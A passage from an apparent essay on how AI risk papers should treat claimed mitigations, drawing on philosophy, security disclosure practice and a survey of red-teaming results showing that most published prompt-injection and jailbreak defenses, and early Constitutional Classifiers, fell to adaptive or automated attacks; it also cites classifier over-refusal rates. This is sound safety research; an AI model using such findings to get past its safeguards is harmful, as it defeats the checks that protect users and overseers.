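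Companies have also sought control over outsiders' reports. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between AI companies and the evaluators who test their models. Two people who knew about the talks said that on October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, although leaders at both had recently promised to let evaluators work freely. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Both companies feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it removed secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose when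 it had made large cuts.

Much of this evidence comes from unhappy employees and anonymous sources, and nobody has measured how often companies soften papers. It is still enough to show that a company's reviewers are poor judges of whether a paper is too gloomy about that company's products. Their conflict of interest matters much less when they only point out a missing reference, because a biased reviewer can still name a real and relevant study, and anyone can look it up. The conflict is therefore a strong reason not to let companies block papers over omissions, but it does not excuse authors from citing a study once somebody has named it.

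Disclosure would reduce the problem without abolishing internal review. Simonite reports that in April 2021 several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to state who had vetted their work and how. With such a statement, readers of the recommendation paper would have known that a manager had asked for a positive tone.

### The lighter burden on other papers

A rule for risk papers alone would also burden only one side, as a reader objected in a comment on Goldberg's essay. It would make criticism slower and harder to publish than papers that introduce more capable models, often called capability papers.

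If risk papers had to cite mitigations, current conference rules would do little to make capability papers cite risks in return. A capability paper can meet the NeurIPS requirements with general remarks about misuse, without citing published evidence that similar models leak data or produce biased text. ICML's 2026 request for a discussion of risks would not cover most papers that present a better general-purpose model. The rules place no special duty on risk papers either, so adding a duty to cite mitigations and changing nothing else would create the imbalance.

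Pressure inside companies can have the same effect without a written rule. The insiders in eWeek's account said that OpenAI preferred to publicize favorable findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Evidence about job losses would be as useful to readers of that report as evidence about time saved would be to readers of a paper on job losses.

However, companies can sometimes gain commercially from bad news. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI in 2025, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that suited it, after the company's chief executive repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. If Sacks was right, a company could gain from a risk paper that left out existing mitigations, and a citation rule would be a useful check on such omissions.

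Unequal treatment is a reason to extend the rule to capability papers. Until conferences do that, editors apply a double standard when they reject a risk paper for its omissions but accept capability papers with similar ones. The risk paper's readers would still benefit from the missing reference.

### How balance can mislead

Balance, which supporters of a citation rule often appeal to, can give a false picture of the evidence. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers had published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that human activity was contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it. Climate scientists had by then largely agreed on the human contribution, so reporters who followed the professional norm of presenting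 both sides made a lopsided body of evidence look like an open dispute.

The same could happen with mitigations. Suppose ten groups test a method for removing bias from a model, and nine find that the bias returns when they reword the questions. A paper that cites one failure and one success looks fair, but its readers will think the method has about an even chance of working. The comparison with newspapers has limits. The Boykoffs studied what reporters wrote, not what readers came to believe, and researchers can check a reference more easily than most newspaper readers can. A paper can also cite a mitigation without giving it equal weight, as the Stochastic Parrots paper does in its passage on distillation.

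Readers can end up with false beliefs even when every study they see is genuine. James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner (2020) modeled this mathematically in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, drawing on the tobacco industry's efforts to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

Their model begins with a choice between two actions, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B in fact succeeds slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but the scientists do not know whether its probability is 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. Each scientist starts with some degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favor B try it n times and report the number of successes, k, while those who favor A learn nothing new. The scientists then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. A result of k successes in n trials multiplies the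 odds that B is better by:

((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n)

If more than half the trials succeed, the exponent is positive and the odds rise. If fewer than half succeed, they fall.

Weatherall and his co-authors then add policymakers, who run no trials and learn from the scientists they are in touch with. The policymakers also hear from a propagandist who wants them to choose A. He collects the scientists' real results but passes on only those in which B succeeded in half the trials or fewer. The policymakers update on these results as they would on any other evidence.

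To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose B succeeds 60 percent of the time (ε = 0.1) and ten scientists each run ten trials per round. A typical study has six successes, which multiplies the odds in B's favor by 1.5², or 2.25. By chance, about 17 percent of studies have four successes or fewer and wrongly lower those odds. In an average round, the exponents from the ten studies add up to 20, so the odds for a policymaker who read them all would rise more than 3,000-fold.

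Now suppose the policymaker hears directly from one scientist, and the propagandist screens the other nine. In an average round, the scientist adds 2 to the exponent and the studies the propagandist selects subtract about 4.2, so the odds that B is better fall to about 40 percent of what they were. After five such rounds, a policymaker who began undecided would be about 99 percent confident in the wrong answer, while the scientists, who see one another's results, would be moving toward the right one.

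Larger studies leave the propagandist far fewer misleading results to share. With 100 trials each, only about 2 percent of studies would show B succeeding in fewer than half, and the policymaker would learn the truth from the one scientist despite the propagandist. In simulations by Weatherall and his co-authors, the propagandist did best when studies were small and the real difference between the actions was slight. Policymakers were less likely to be misled when they heard directly from more scientists. Adding scientists they did not hear from could make them more likely to be misled, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from.

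A company reviewer who asks authors to add only the encouraging studies of a mitigation selects evidence as the propagandist does, though perhaps in good faith. A company that withholds its unflattering results does the same, since outsiders then see only the results it chose to release. So do risk paper authors who cite only the tests in which a safeguard failed. The policymakers in the model go wrong because they do not allow for this selection, but a reader who knows that a company chose the studies can discount them.

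The model therefore counts against one-sided citation by anyone. It supports requiring authors to report failures and successes in proportion to the evidence, but it doesn't justify a reviewer blocking a paper merely because additional references would make it more optimistic.

### The cost of completeness

Authors who took "cite existing mitigations" literally would also have a great deal to read. In 2025, researchers classifying AI mitigations extracted 831 entries from 13 frameworks published since 2023. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take an author about 208 hours, or more than five working weeks.

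Most of the 831 mitigations would be irrelevant to any one paper, and different frameworks probably list some of the same measures. The researchers sorted the mitigations into 23 subcategories, with an average of 36 in each. But they grouped them by kind of measure, such as technical safeguards or disclosure practices, rather than by the harm each one reduces, so an author writing about leaked personal data would have to look in several subcategories. The frameworks also used some terms inconsistently, so two entries with the same name could call for different work by different people. One such term is "red teaming", which usually means testing a system by attacking it.

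The citations would take up little space, but for the rule to be useful, authors would also have to explain how much each mitigation changes the risk. At 30 words each, 36 explanations would fill about two of the nine pages that NeurIPS allows. Many of these mitigations come from lists of recommended practices, so authors would often have no test results to report.

Outside researchers would also struggle to cite deployed mitigations, because companies do not publish everything they install. A university group cannot cite a filter it does not know about, and an employee of the company may not have permission to mention it. If new mitigations keep appearing while a paper is under review, a reviewer who wants to delay the paper can keep asking for more citations.

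These burdens count against the requirement itself, at least when it has no limit. They fall hardest on small groups, which have fewer people to search for mitigations. A sensible limit would require authors to cite only the best-known mitigations for the particular harm. Anyone who thought another was missing would have to name it and say which of the paper's claims it would change.

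## The intermediate view: weigh each claim by its evidence

The intermediate view, between a compulsory citation rule and no rule, is that authors should address the mitigations relevant to their argument but give each one only the weight its evidence supports. An author who knows of a relevant safeguard would have to mention it. If nobody outside the company had tested it, the author could say so in a sentence and leave the conclusion unchanged. If good tests showed that the harm had become rare, the author would have to change the conclusion.

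Nobody seems to have stated this whole view for AI risk papers, but several people hold parts of it. Bender was willing to add references but maintained that work on smaller models had not gone far enough. ACL Rolling Review lets authors answer no to its checklist questions if they explain why. In an online discussion of AI safety papers that overlook older research, one researcher said authors could mention the earlier work, explain why it does not apply, or show which problem it fails to solve. The rest comes from philosophers and a security researcher who studied how evidence supports or defeats a conclusion, without having risk papers in mind.

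### Rebutting and undercutting

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock studies reasoning that justifies a conclusion but leaves it open to revision. He imagines someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some swans are not white. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, a reliable acquaintance, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for believing Herbert. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

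A mitigation claim can either rebut or undercut a risk paper's conclusion. Suppose a paper reports that a chatbot revealed personal details in 12 of 100 attempts and concludes that the chatbot leaks personal data. If a university group repeats the test on the current version and finds no leaks in 1,000 attempts, its result rebuts the conclusion. If the company replies only that it has replaced the model since the test, its reply undercuts the conclusion, because the old results may no longer describe the product. The new model could leak less, as much or more. The authors should respond to the university group by comparing the two sets of results and probably revising their conclusion. To answer the company, they could test the new model or state which version they tested and when.

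A company's bare statement that it has fixed the leak is testimony, like Herbert's, so it counts as a rebuttal. Other people can then undercut it, for instance by showing that the company tested only ten old prompts. On Pollock's account, defeating the company's statement restores the paper's original conclusion, so the authors would not need to find a new leak. Pollock also considers a tie, in which two reliable people come indoors and disagree about whether it is raining. A listener with no other evidence should suspend judgment. Readers are in the same position when two equally good tests of a safeguard disagree, and authors can help them most by reporting both results.

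Many published methods neither rebut nor undercut the paper they supposedly answer. For example, a paper about distillation gives no reason to doubt a measurement of how much electricity a particular company used. But it would rebut a claim that nobody can make language models more efficient.

Pollock also discusses how evidence ages. People have to presume that most things stay as they were when last observed, but the presumption weakens over time. If a fact has probability ρ of still holding one period later, he gives the probability that it holds after Δt periods as:

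½(2ρ − 1)^Δt + ½

Suppose a chatbot that leaks one month has a 95 percent chance of still leaking the next. By this formula, the chance that it still leaks is about 64 percent after a year and 54 percent after two. The figure approaches 50 percent because, in the formula, a fixed leak is as likely to return as an existing leak is to be fixed. If companies never reintroduced a leak they had fixed, the chances would be 54 percent after a year and 29 percent after two. Either way, an old finding gradually becomes weaker evidence, and so does an old test of a safeguard if the company has kept changing the model.

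### What "fixed" can mean

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) explains that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can establish that it is secure. This difficulty affects every claim to have fixed a security problem. Security concerns an indefinite future, so a system that has survived every attack so far may fail tomorrow. Herley mentions that he had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not prove the password safe, and no record could refute a prediction that someone will eventually guess it.

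He mainly targets advice of the form "you are not secure unless you do X", such as "change your passwords regularly". Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without X, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of supposedly necessary ones, but no observation can remove any.

"Fixed" is a different kind of claim because it means that a measure is sufficient to prevent the harm. Herley accepts that such claims are testable. A single successful attack refutes them, but they can't be proven by any number of failed attacks. Critics therefore cannot reasonably ask a company to prove that a fix will always hold, but they can ask who tried to break it, for how long and with what methods. A reviewer should likewise read "fixed" as "not yet broken by these tests" and judge it by how hard the tests were.

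Companies often make the weaker claim that a measure improves safety, but Herley points out that this claim can also escape refutation. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Similarly, fixing a weakness may show no benefit while attackers have an easier way in. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit from a defense. As a partial remedy, Herley proposes that whoever makes the claim state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, a company could claim that its filter will halve the share of requests for stolen card numbers that its chatbot fulfills, which would be shown false if the share stayed the same.

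Risk papers should meet the same standard. No one can refute an undated prediction that someone will misuse a model. Herley also objects to vague conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", since a defender can never show that an attacker was motivated enough.

His argument applies less to harms without an adversary. An engineer can measure the electricity that a training run used, and later attacks will not change that measurement. Even in security, some evidence is stronger than other evidence when proof is lacking.

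### A worked example

We can use probability theory to compare the evidence for a fix. The numbers in the following example are invented. "Fixed" means that a harm now occurs below some agreed rate, so a harm can be fixed even if it still happens occasionally.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30 percent probability that a company has fixed a particular harm. The company then announces a fix. Companies in this example make such an announcement 90 percent of the time when they have fixed the harm and 60 percent of the time when they have not, perhaps because they tested the measure poorly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the harm is fixed becomes:

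(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

Now suppose that the reader hears no announcement but learns that the system has passed an independent adaptive test. A fixed system passes 80 percent of the time and an unfixed one 10 percent of the time. Starting again from 30 percent, the probability becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the harm is fixed, divided by the chance of seeing it if the harm isn't fixed. The reader multiplies the prior odds of a fix by this ratio.

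| Evidence | Chance if fixed | Chance if not fixed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a fix, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company announces a fix | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 |
| The system passes the independent test | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.84 |
| The system fails the independent test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The third row assumes that the company's decision to announce is related to the test result only through the state of the fix. A second press release repeating the first would add no evidence, because the company would issue it in the same circumstances.

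The announcement is weak evidence here because companies so often make it when the harm remains. If they did so in only 11 percent of those cases, it would be about as strong as the independent test. A company with a long record of accurate announcements could deserve more trust than it gets in this example. Readers can also start from different estimates. Someone who began at 70 percent would reach 78 percent on the announcement alone, about where the first reader ends up after the test. An author and a company reviewer could both reason correctly and still disagree about how seriously to take the same announcement, so it helps if they state their assumptions.

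### The cost of being wrong

The calculation shows how probable a fix is but not whether that is probable enough to rely on. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that deciding what is probable enough depends partly on ethics. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and the right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

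A simple rule captures the idea. Let p be the probability that a harm is fixed, L the loss from trusting a fix that does not work, and W the loss from distrusting one that does. Trusting the fix has the lower expected loss when:

p > L / (L + W)

If misplaced trust and misplaced doubt are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, so in the invented example the independent test would be enough but the announcement would not. If the harm is the leak of medical records and misplaced trust is nine times as bad as misplaced doubt, the threshold is 90 percent, and even the test and the announcement together would not be enough. If misplaced trust is only half as bad as misplaced doubt, as it might be for a tool that sometimes suggests clumsy wording, the threshold falls to 33 percent and the announcement would be enough.

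Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, because they cannot know every use others will make of a result. For example, someone might be confident enough in a batch of polio vaccine to give it to pet monkeys but not to children. Rudner had anticipated this reply, writing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

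Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument by showing that scientists also run this risk when they choose methods and classify data. Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. A false positive makes dioxins look more dangerous than they are and can lead to excessive regulation, while a false negative can lead to too little regulation, which harms public health. For any given test, a researcher can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

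Douglas described three examinations of the same rat liver slides from a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Among 50 rats given the middle dose, the original team found 20 with liver tumors. A pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency found 27 in 1980, and a panel assembled at the paper industry's request found nine in 1990. Pathologists had adopted new classification standards in the meantime, so the low count doesn't prove bias. But the panel's seven members disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its regulation after the panel's review.

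People who test AI safeguards face similar choices, such as whether to count a chatbot's vague or partly wrong reply to a dangerous request as harmful. Counting these borderline replies as harmless lowers the reported attack success rate, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot undo that decision. Jeffrey's advice is still a good default for authors, because a hospital and a novelist can apply different thresholds to the same published evidence. But they can do so only if the testers explain how they handled the borderline replies.

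An editor cannot fully follow Jeffrey's advice, because they must either accept a paper or reject it. Publishing an outdated warning may mislead readers until someone corrects it, and some will never see the correction. Rejecting a sound warning may keep readers from learning about the risk at all, which is usually the worse mistake when the harm is serious and there is little evidence for a fix.

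### When a claim should count against a paper

These arguments suggest that a mitigation claim should meet five conditions before it counts against publication. The claim should concern the same harm and the same systems as the paper, rest on public evidence, describe a measure already in force, and be strong enough to change the paper's conclusion.

A measure against one harm does not weaken a paper's evidence of a different harm. Smart Reply's change of pronouns, for example, would not weaken a paper about other kinds of gender bias. A safeguard in one company's product also does not reduce the risk from a model that anyone can download and run without that safeguard.

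Authors need public evidence to judge how much weight a test deserves. If the company shows its results only to the reviewer, the authors cannot tell a strong test from a mere announcement. An independent tester can publish how many attacks succeeded and how long the testers tried without publishing the attacks themselves.

In computer security, a fix can exist without protecting users. Beer (2022), of Google's Project Zero, which searches for security flaws, described flaws in a graphics processor found in many Android phones. The supplier had fixed them, but the fixes had not yet reached affected phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and wrote that a flaw is fixed for a user only when that user has installed the update. The equivalent for AI would be a safeguard that a developer has added to its own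 chatbot while other companies still sell products built on the old model.

This condition depends on the paper's claim. A method that has worked only in a laboratory can refute the claim that a harm is unavoidable, but not the claim that people are being harmed now.

The last condition protects papers whose main point would still hold. A finding that a model leaked data in 2024 remains true after the company fixes the leak, as long as the paper does not apply it to today's model. The same condition limits Dean's objection about energy. Better measurements could change the 284-ton estimate in the Stochastic Parrots paper, but they would not affect its argument for documenting training data. His objection about bias did not meet the condition of public evidence, because he named no study.

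A claim may still deserve a citation if it fails one of these conditions. Even when a claim meets them all, reviewers should usually ask for a revision before rejecting the paper.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The authors omit a relevant mitigation that would not change their conclusion | Add a citation and say briefly what the mitigation achieves |
| The authors present results from an old version as current | State the version and date, or repeat the test |
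| The authors omit good evidence that the harm is now rarer | Report that evidence and revise the estimate |
| The authors say that nothing can reduce the harm, but a tested method does | Remove or narrow the statement |
| The authors include details that would help attackers before a fix is in force | Delay those details until a set date |
| The main conclusion fails on evidence that meets all five conditions, and the authors refuse to revise it | Reject the paper |

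Rejection would be rare under this scheme, since most authors would rather narrow a claim than lose a publication. Reviewers must still judge whether two harms are the same and whether a test was sound, but in most rows of the table the authors can publish their answer.

### How computer security handles fixes

Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish a flaw that someone may soon fix. They can usually publish once it is fixed. Describing an unfixed flaw in detail is dangerous because attackers can use the description. Once users have installed the fix, the details are much less useful to attackers but still useful to other engineers.

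Project Zero sets a deadline so that a company cannot delay publication by leaving a flaw unfixed. Willis explains that the team reports a flaw privately and gives the company 90 days to fix it. If the company meets the deadline, users have a further 30 days to install the update before the details appear. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes them when the 90 days run out. In 2025, it also began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each report, which company and product are affected and when the deadline falls, but withholds the technical details. The November 3, 2026 update of Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these reports, included a macOS flaw that the team had reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

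Companies seem able to work within such limits. When Project Zero introduced its 2020 policy, it said companies were fixing 97.7 percent of reported flaws within 90 days, according to Security Magazine. Under that policy, a company whose fix proved incomplete got no new deadline. Project Zero added the details to the existing report, even if the report was already public.

Incomplete fixes matter because attackers return to them. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available. Maddie Stone of Project Zero found in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. She considers a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning it stops all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning the correction is applied everywhere it is needed. Companies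 often blocked only the route that the researcher had demonstrated.

The pattern continued in 2022. Stone (2022) counted 18 exploited zero-days in the first half of the year and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. In one case, Apple's engineers had added a check that a size was not too large but no check that it was not too small. In another, engineers fixed a flaw in the software behind the Safari browser in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw again by 2022. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, Stone (2023) reported that 17 of the 41 exploited zero-days in all of 2022 were variants of previously reported flaws.

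Stone counted only flaws that attackers exploited, and many successful patches never appear in such a count, so these figures do not mean that two in five patches fail. They show that a fix can be real and in place but still too narrow. Editors therefore have a reason to publish findings about flaws that companies have already patched, because engineers can use them to look for related ones. The same problem arises in AI when a developer blocks a published jailbreak but not a reworded version of it.

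Reviewers sometimes ask researchers who submit an attack paper to include a defense as well, which is useful when they have a good one. Requiring a defense for acceptance would hold back papers on the attacks that are hardest to stop, and it could encourage researchers to add a weak defense just to satisfy reviewers. Readers would then have another mitigation claim with little evidence behind it. Stone suggested a more practical way for researchers to help, in which companies show them a planned patch early so they can check whether it covers the whole flaw.

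A paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, published in Science in October 2025, shows how this approach can work for an AI risk. The Microsoft researchers and their collaborators had found a weakness in the software that companies use to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous material. They told the people responsible for the software in confidence, worked with them on a patch and held the paper until the patch was out. They kept the most sensitive information out of the public version and arranged for approved researchers to request it. They reported that the patched software still missed some of the dangerous designs.

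## How claimed fixes for jailbreaks and prompt injection have held up

Jailbreaks and prompt injection offer unusually good evidence on whether claimed fixes last, because testers can attack a defense and compare their success rate with the one its designers published. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and broke most of the defenses they studied. But over the same period, a few companies made their products much harder to attack.

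### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), by fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, presented attacks on twelve defenses. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their designers' own evaluations. The new attacks worked in more than 90 percent of test cases against most of the twelve.

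The two sets of figures differ so much because the tests were different. Designers had usually run a fixed list of attacks from earlier papers, or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive tests, using three automated methods and an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to succeed and checked the successes by hand so that scoring errors would not inflate the results.

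| Kind of defense | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Extra text reminds the model whose instructions to follow or what to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Further training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
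| Filters | A separate program labels text as safe or unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| Hidden checks | A test that the attacker does not know about shows whether planted text has redirected the model | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

MetaSecAlign gives the clearest comparison because its designers and Nasr and colleagues both evaluated it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests AI assistants for prompt injection during simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The designers reported an attack success rate of 2 percent, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96 percent. Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection, since attacks succeeded in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the design and in 95 percent when the attacker knew everything.

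People were still better attackers than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, one automated method succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human competitors succeeded every time. The human figure comes from hundreds of people working on the same problems, so a lone attacker would probably do worse.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defense that stopped casual attackers and delayed skilled ones would therefore still count as a failure. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against ranking the twelve defenses by their scores, since they tested each one mostly on the benchmarks its designers had used.

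For about a decade, image recognition researchers have also published defenses against doctored images, and others have regularly broken them with variants of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think the designers of language model defenses have tested their work even less rigorously.

### How the test changes the score

A large, careful test can produce an attack success rate of zero. PromptArmor is a defense that uses a language model to find and delete malicious instructions before an AI assistant reads them. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 629 AgentDojo scenarios. Attacks succeeded in about 55 percent of cases without a defense and in 0.00 percent when GPT-4.1 did the checking, although a test of that size can't rule out a small failure rate. These attacks were static. Shi and colleagues also report that PromptArmor withstood adaptive attacks they designed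 themselves, but it was not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tried to break.

Shi and colleagues ran some rival defenses through the same static test, and their results show how much a score depends on the test. Attacks got past MELON in only 3 percent of cases, compared with 76 and 95 percent when Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on a different model. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks on their benchmark. On AgentDojo it missed 49 percent of the contaminated inputs, so the claim failed on new test cases even without an adaptive attacker.

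In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses against static and adaptive attacks. For each defense, they recorded the success rate of the most successful attack of each type. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On another, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

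These averages are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones, which take more resources, on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack from the start, the choice of cases accounts for part of the rise. But their adaptive attacks may also have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. Several defenses, including MetaSecAlign, failed in at most half of the cases here, whereas MetaSecAlign failed in 96 percent in the earlier paper, though the models and test cases also differed. Adaptive attacks therefore have no single success rate against a given defense, and a paper that quotes one should say how hard the attackers tried.

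He and colleagues also propose their own defense, which trains a model to check whether each action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it in under 10 percent of cases, with averages of 2.9 and 3.8 percent on the two models. This is better evidence than most designers of the twelve defenses had offered, because the tests were adaptive, but this defense's designers ran the tests themselves.

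The length of a test also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine configurations, including one with no defense, over more than 20,000 attacks. The model's system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, contained three secrets, such as an access token. A second AI system tried to extract them, sending ten prompts per round and learning from the replies.

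After 25 rounds, none of the defenses had failed completely, though most had begun to leak. In longer runs, five did fail completely. The first, a filter on incoming messages, lasted until round 39. The last, which repeated the security rules at the beginning and end of the prompt, lasted until round 277, so a test that stopped at round 200 would have missed its failure.

Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, regardless of how the attacker words the request. Deep and colleagues repeated the test and again found no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks in these repeats, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

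The result is weaker than it looks, because the scoring program counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared verbatim in the reply, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A reply that conveyed a secret in some other form could have passed the filter without being counted. Deep and colleagues also tested all the other defenses together, without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 produced a leak, and none of those scored high enough to contain a complete secret. The combination of imperfect defenses therefore did nearly as well as the filter in that test. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

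An exact-match filter is suitable for protecting a password, which the developer knows in advance, but it is much less useful against jailbreaks because nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless, for that harder problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the developers first write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content they permit and forbid. Their constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many sample requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers use programs to vary these by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks.

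The developers use these samples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request before the model answers. The other scores the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. When a new danger appears, they can change the constitution, generate new samples and train again.

Anthropic tested an early version by inviting 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000 for one. The testers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. Some testers extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

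One reported attack appeared to succeed. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, because they traced it to an installation error that let users receive a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. That is fair in a paper about a method, but a public claim about a product would have to count the attack, since users get the faulty installation along with the method.

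The early version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues trained a lighter one. In an automated test, it refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. But the paper's best evidence of strength, the thousands of hours of human attacks, came from the early version.

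Anthropic kept testing the older design, and it eventually failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 further attempts. Four were universal jailbreaks, which testers said took them 27 hours on average. The older design failed partly because it judged the model's answer without seeing the request. Anthropic's new classifiers judge the two together, which roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities.

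The version Anthropic built for everyday use works in two stages. The first stage checks every conversation with very little compute, using numbers the protected model has already produced, and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic for a month and found it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

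That is real progress, but the count is too small to show how much. If the new system had been as weak as the older design, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in that many attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. This assumes that each attempt had an equal and independent chance of success.

An intermediate version also got through Anthropic's bounty program without a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert testers outside the program later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues announced what they believe is the first fully automated method of finding universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Passing a bounty program is good evidence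 that most skilled people will fail to break a system in the time available, but weaker evidence that specialists with better tools will fail.

A successful jailbreak can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. It normally answered 74 percent correctly, but its score fell to 32 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive bad advice, although the gap between the two results suggests that other jailbreaks could reduce accuracy less.

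### Progress in some products and not in others

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, works with companies to test their safeguards. It has found large improvements, but according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts have also found universal jailbreaks for every system they have tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden answers about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

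For one leading system, the experts took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. It does not name the two systems, which may come from different companies, so the comparison does not show that any one company improved fortyfold.

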